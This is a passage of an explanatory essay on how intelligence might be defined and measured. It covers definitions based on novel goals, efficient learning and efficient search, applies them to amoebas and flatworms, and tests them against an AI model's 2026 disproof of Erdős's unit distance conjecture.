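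Koenigshofer also thinks logic derives from our grasp of these relations. If he is right, an ability that selection favoured because it helped people deal with fires and floods also lets them do number theory. Intelligence would then be an evolutionary adaptation, but we couldn't measure it by how well someone copes with the conditions in which it evolved.

### Novel goals and efficient learning

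Some theorists define intelligence by problem solving rather than survival, most obviously as the ability to solve complex problems. Chen's main objection is that "complex" is inexact, because a task can be hard for one person and easy for another. Skill at mazes isn't a reliable measure of intelligence, since some slime moulds can find the shortest path through one, and we don't think a mouse that runs a maze faster than a person is more intelligent. Chen also points out that someone inside a strong, fast robot could solve many more problems than before without becoming more intelligent.

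Gignac and Szodorai replace "complex" with "novel", defining human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition of artificial intelligence differs only in replacing those processes with computational algorithms. They include "maximal" to separate ability from habit, since people who do well on intelligence tests don't always seek out intellectual activity; the correlation is only about 0.45. The goal must be novel because they want to separate intelligence from achievement and expertise. If a pupil has practised 500 pattern puzzles, her score on the next one partly reflects that practice.

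This definition fits Portia's detour and the candle problem, and it doesn't require the solver to benefit. Its weakness is that whether a goal is novel depends on what the solver has met before, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for an AI system that has learned from much of the internet. "Novel goal" is also slightly misleading, because a chess player in an unfamiliar position has the same goal as always and only the problem is new.

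In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalise. Suppose a child learns a card game from five examples, while a computer needs 50,000 and plays slightly better afterwards. The computer would score higher on a test of skill, but the child is probably more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

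Chen thinks that defining intelligence as efficient learning would make people far less intelligent than AI systems, which can learn from hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. This objection applies if efficiency is measured only by time. Chollet's definition also considers how much experience the learner needs, so a computer's need for 50,000 examples counts against it even if it processes them in a minute.

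Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of the abilities that make up intelligence. The spider Portia is evidence for their objection, because it solves its problem without any sign of having acquired a skill. Chollet also argued that tests of AI should measure a specifically human-like form of intelligence. This makes it easier to choose the tasks, but it makes the definition of little use for comparing people with spiders.

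### Intelligence as efficient search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure that they apply to single cells. They build on work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem solving as a search through possible situations from a starting point to a goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin also specify which moves are impossible, how the solver ranks situations, and how far ahead it looks. They then compare the organism with something that moves at random under the same conditions:

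K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the organism's search)

K is 0 if the organism does no better than chance, and it rises by 1 for each tenfold saving in time or energy.

Their first case is an amoeba crawling towards a chemical signal 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. An amoeba that wanders at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so they estimate that it would need between 100² / 40 = 250 and 100² / 30 ≈ 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. An amoeba that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

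The second case is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride, which destroys the heads of most worms within three days. By day 37, the worms have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new heads and the old ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right ten to change, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one set every 30 hours, a blind search would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

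That figure depends heavily on the number ten, which was assumed rather than measured. If the worm had to change only two, there would be about 3.6 million pairs, and the same cells could try them all in 46 days. K would then be log₁₀ (46 / 37), or about 0.09, barely better than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the model of blind search behind it, but see an advantage in having to state such assumptions openly.

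The size of the problem also limits K. Suppose a woman uses clues to get a four-digit code right on her first attempt. Random guessing would take 10,000 attempts on average, so her K is 4, the highest possible score for that problem. The flatworm's K of 21 doesn't mean it is more intelligent than she is. K is more useful for comparing two solvers of the same problem.

Chis-Ciure and Levin also estimate how many steps ahead each organism looks, about one for the amoeba and about 22,000 for the flatworm. The flatworm figure does not answer Chen's complaint about planning, because it is the length of a six-hour stage of the stem cells' cycle, counted in one-second steps, and is not evidence that the worm plans anything.

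### A solver with no life to preserve

In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, more than intelligence. That conclusion is out of date by their own standard, because in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous mathematical problem that had been open for nearly eighty years.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got n^(1 + C / log log n), where C is a constant, by scaling the grid cleverly. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that this would happen for any arrangement of the points. The model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin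 has shown that δ can be 0.014.

According to OpenAI (2026), this was a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or directed at this problem. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, writes in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, that the model solved the problem without human intervention once it was given the problem.

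Gignac and Szodorai require the problem to be new but not the tools, so a problem can still count as novel for the model when it is solved with existing methods. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were known, although their use on this kind of problem appears to be new. Human test-takers also solve new puzzles with familiar shapes. The result does not look like a fluke either, because *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second AI system, working without internet access, that independently arrived at the central structure of the same solution after 15 rounds of exploration.

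The case also helps with Chen's worry that we could test a very intelligent system only on problems whose answers we don't know, and so couldn't mark its work. Nobody knew the answer to Erdős's question, yet mathematicians could check the proof. That kind of checking would not work for a question like how to run a just society, where people also disagree about what a good answer would be.

The model didn't need to eat or feed offspring, so its problem was not an obstacle between an organism and what it needed. A defender of the obstacle account could say the need belonged to the mathematicians. Gignac and Szodorai similarly note that a chess program's goal of winning comes from its programmers. But a student taking an exam also works on problems other people chose, and we don't think less of her solutions for that reason.

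Poth and colleagues could say that a machine is well adapted if it is likely to persist, and that companies keep models that solve problems. But a cheaper model that is very bad at mathematics might stay in use longer. The model's proof would also be just as good even if OpenAI had deleted the model the next day.

The prediction definition seems to do better. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) stresses that a system trained to continue text overturned Erdős's conjecture. This is strong evidence that learning to predict can help produce a problem solver, though Park adds that developers refine such systems with further training. The result doesn't show that solving the problem consisted in predicting accurately. Someone who bet in 1990 that Erdős was wrong would have made a better forecast than he did, but would not have solved the problem.

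Gowers's measure of difficulty helps explain this gap. He imagines giving an expert hints coded in ones and zeros, and measures a problem's difficulty as roughly 2^k + t, where k is the total length of the hints and t is the time the expert then needs. Suppose an expert needs 1,000 hours without hints and 40 hours with a five-digit hint. She could try all 32 possible hints, so the difficulty is about 32 + 40 = 72. For Erdős's problem, "look for a counterexample" would be only a one-digit hint, but it would be valuable because most experts believed the conjecture. The person who bet against Erdős had that hint but not the others needed to solve the problem.

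According to Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, a human solver would have had to be a good mathematician, spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, expect other number systems to be worth exploring, and know the relevant theory well. He credits the model with a vast knowledge of techniques and superhuman patience. These qualities matter little on Gignac and Szodorai's definition, which concerns only what a system can achieve at its best. On Chollet's definition, the vast amount of mathematics in the model's training would lower its score. If its patience led it to try many more dead ends than a person would, its K would be lower too.

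Gowers expects that any mathematical advantage people still have over AI will be one of efficiency, not a kind of thinking that models can't do at all. He found no obvious sign in the model's written reasoning that it searches less efficiently than people do, although he acknowledged that a lot of unseen thought might lie behind each written step.
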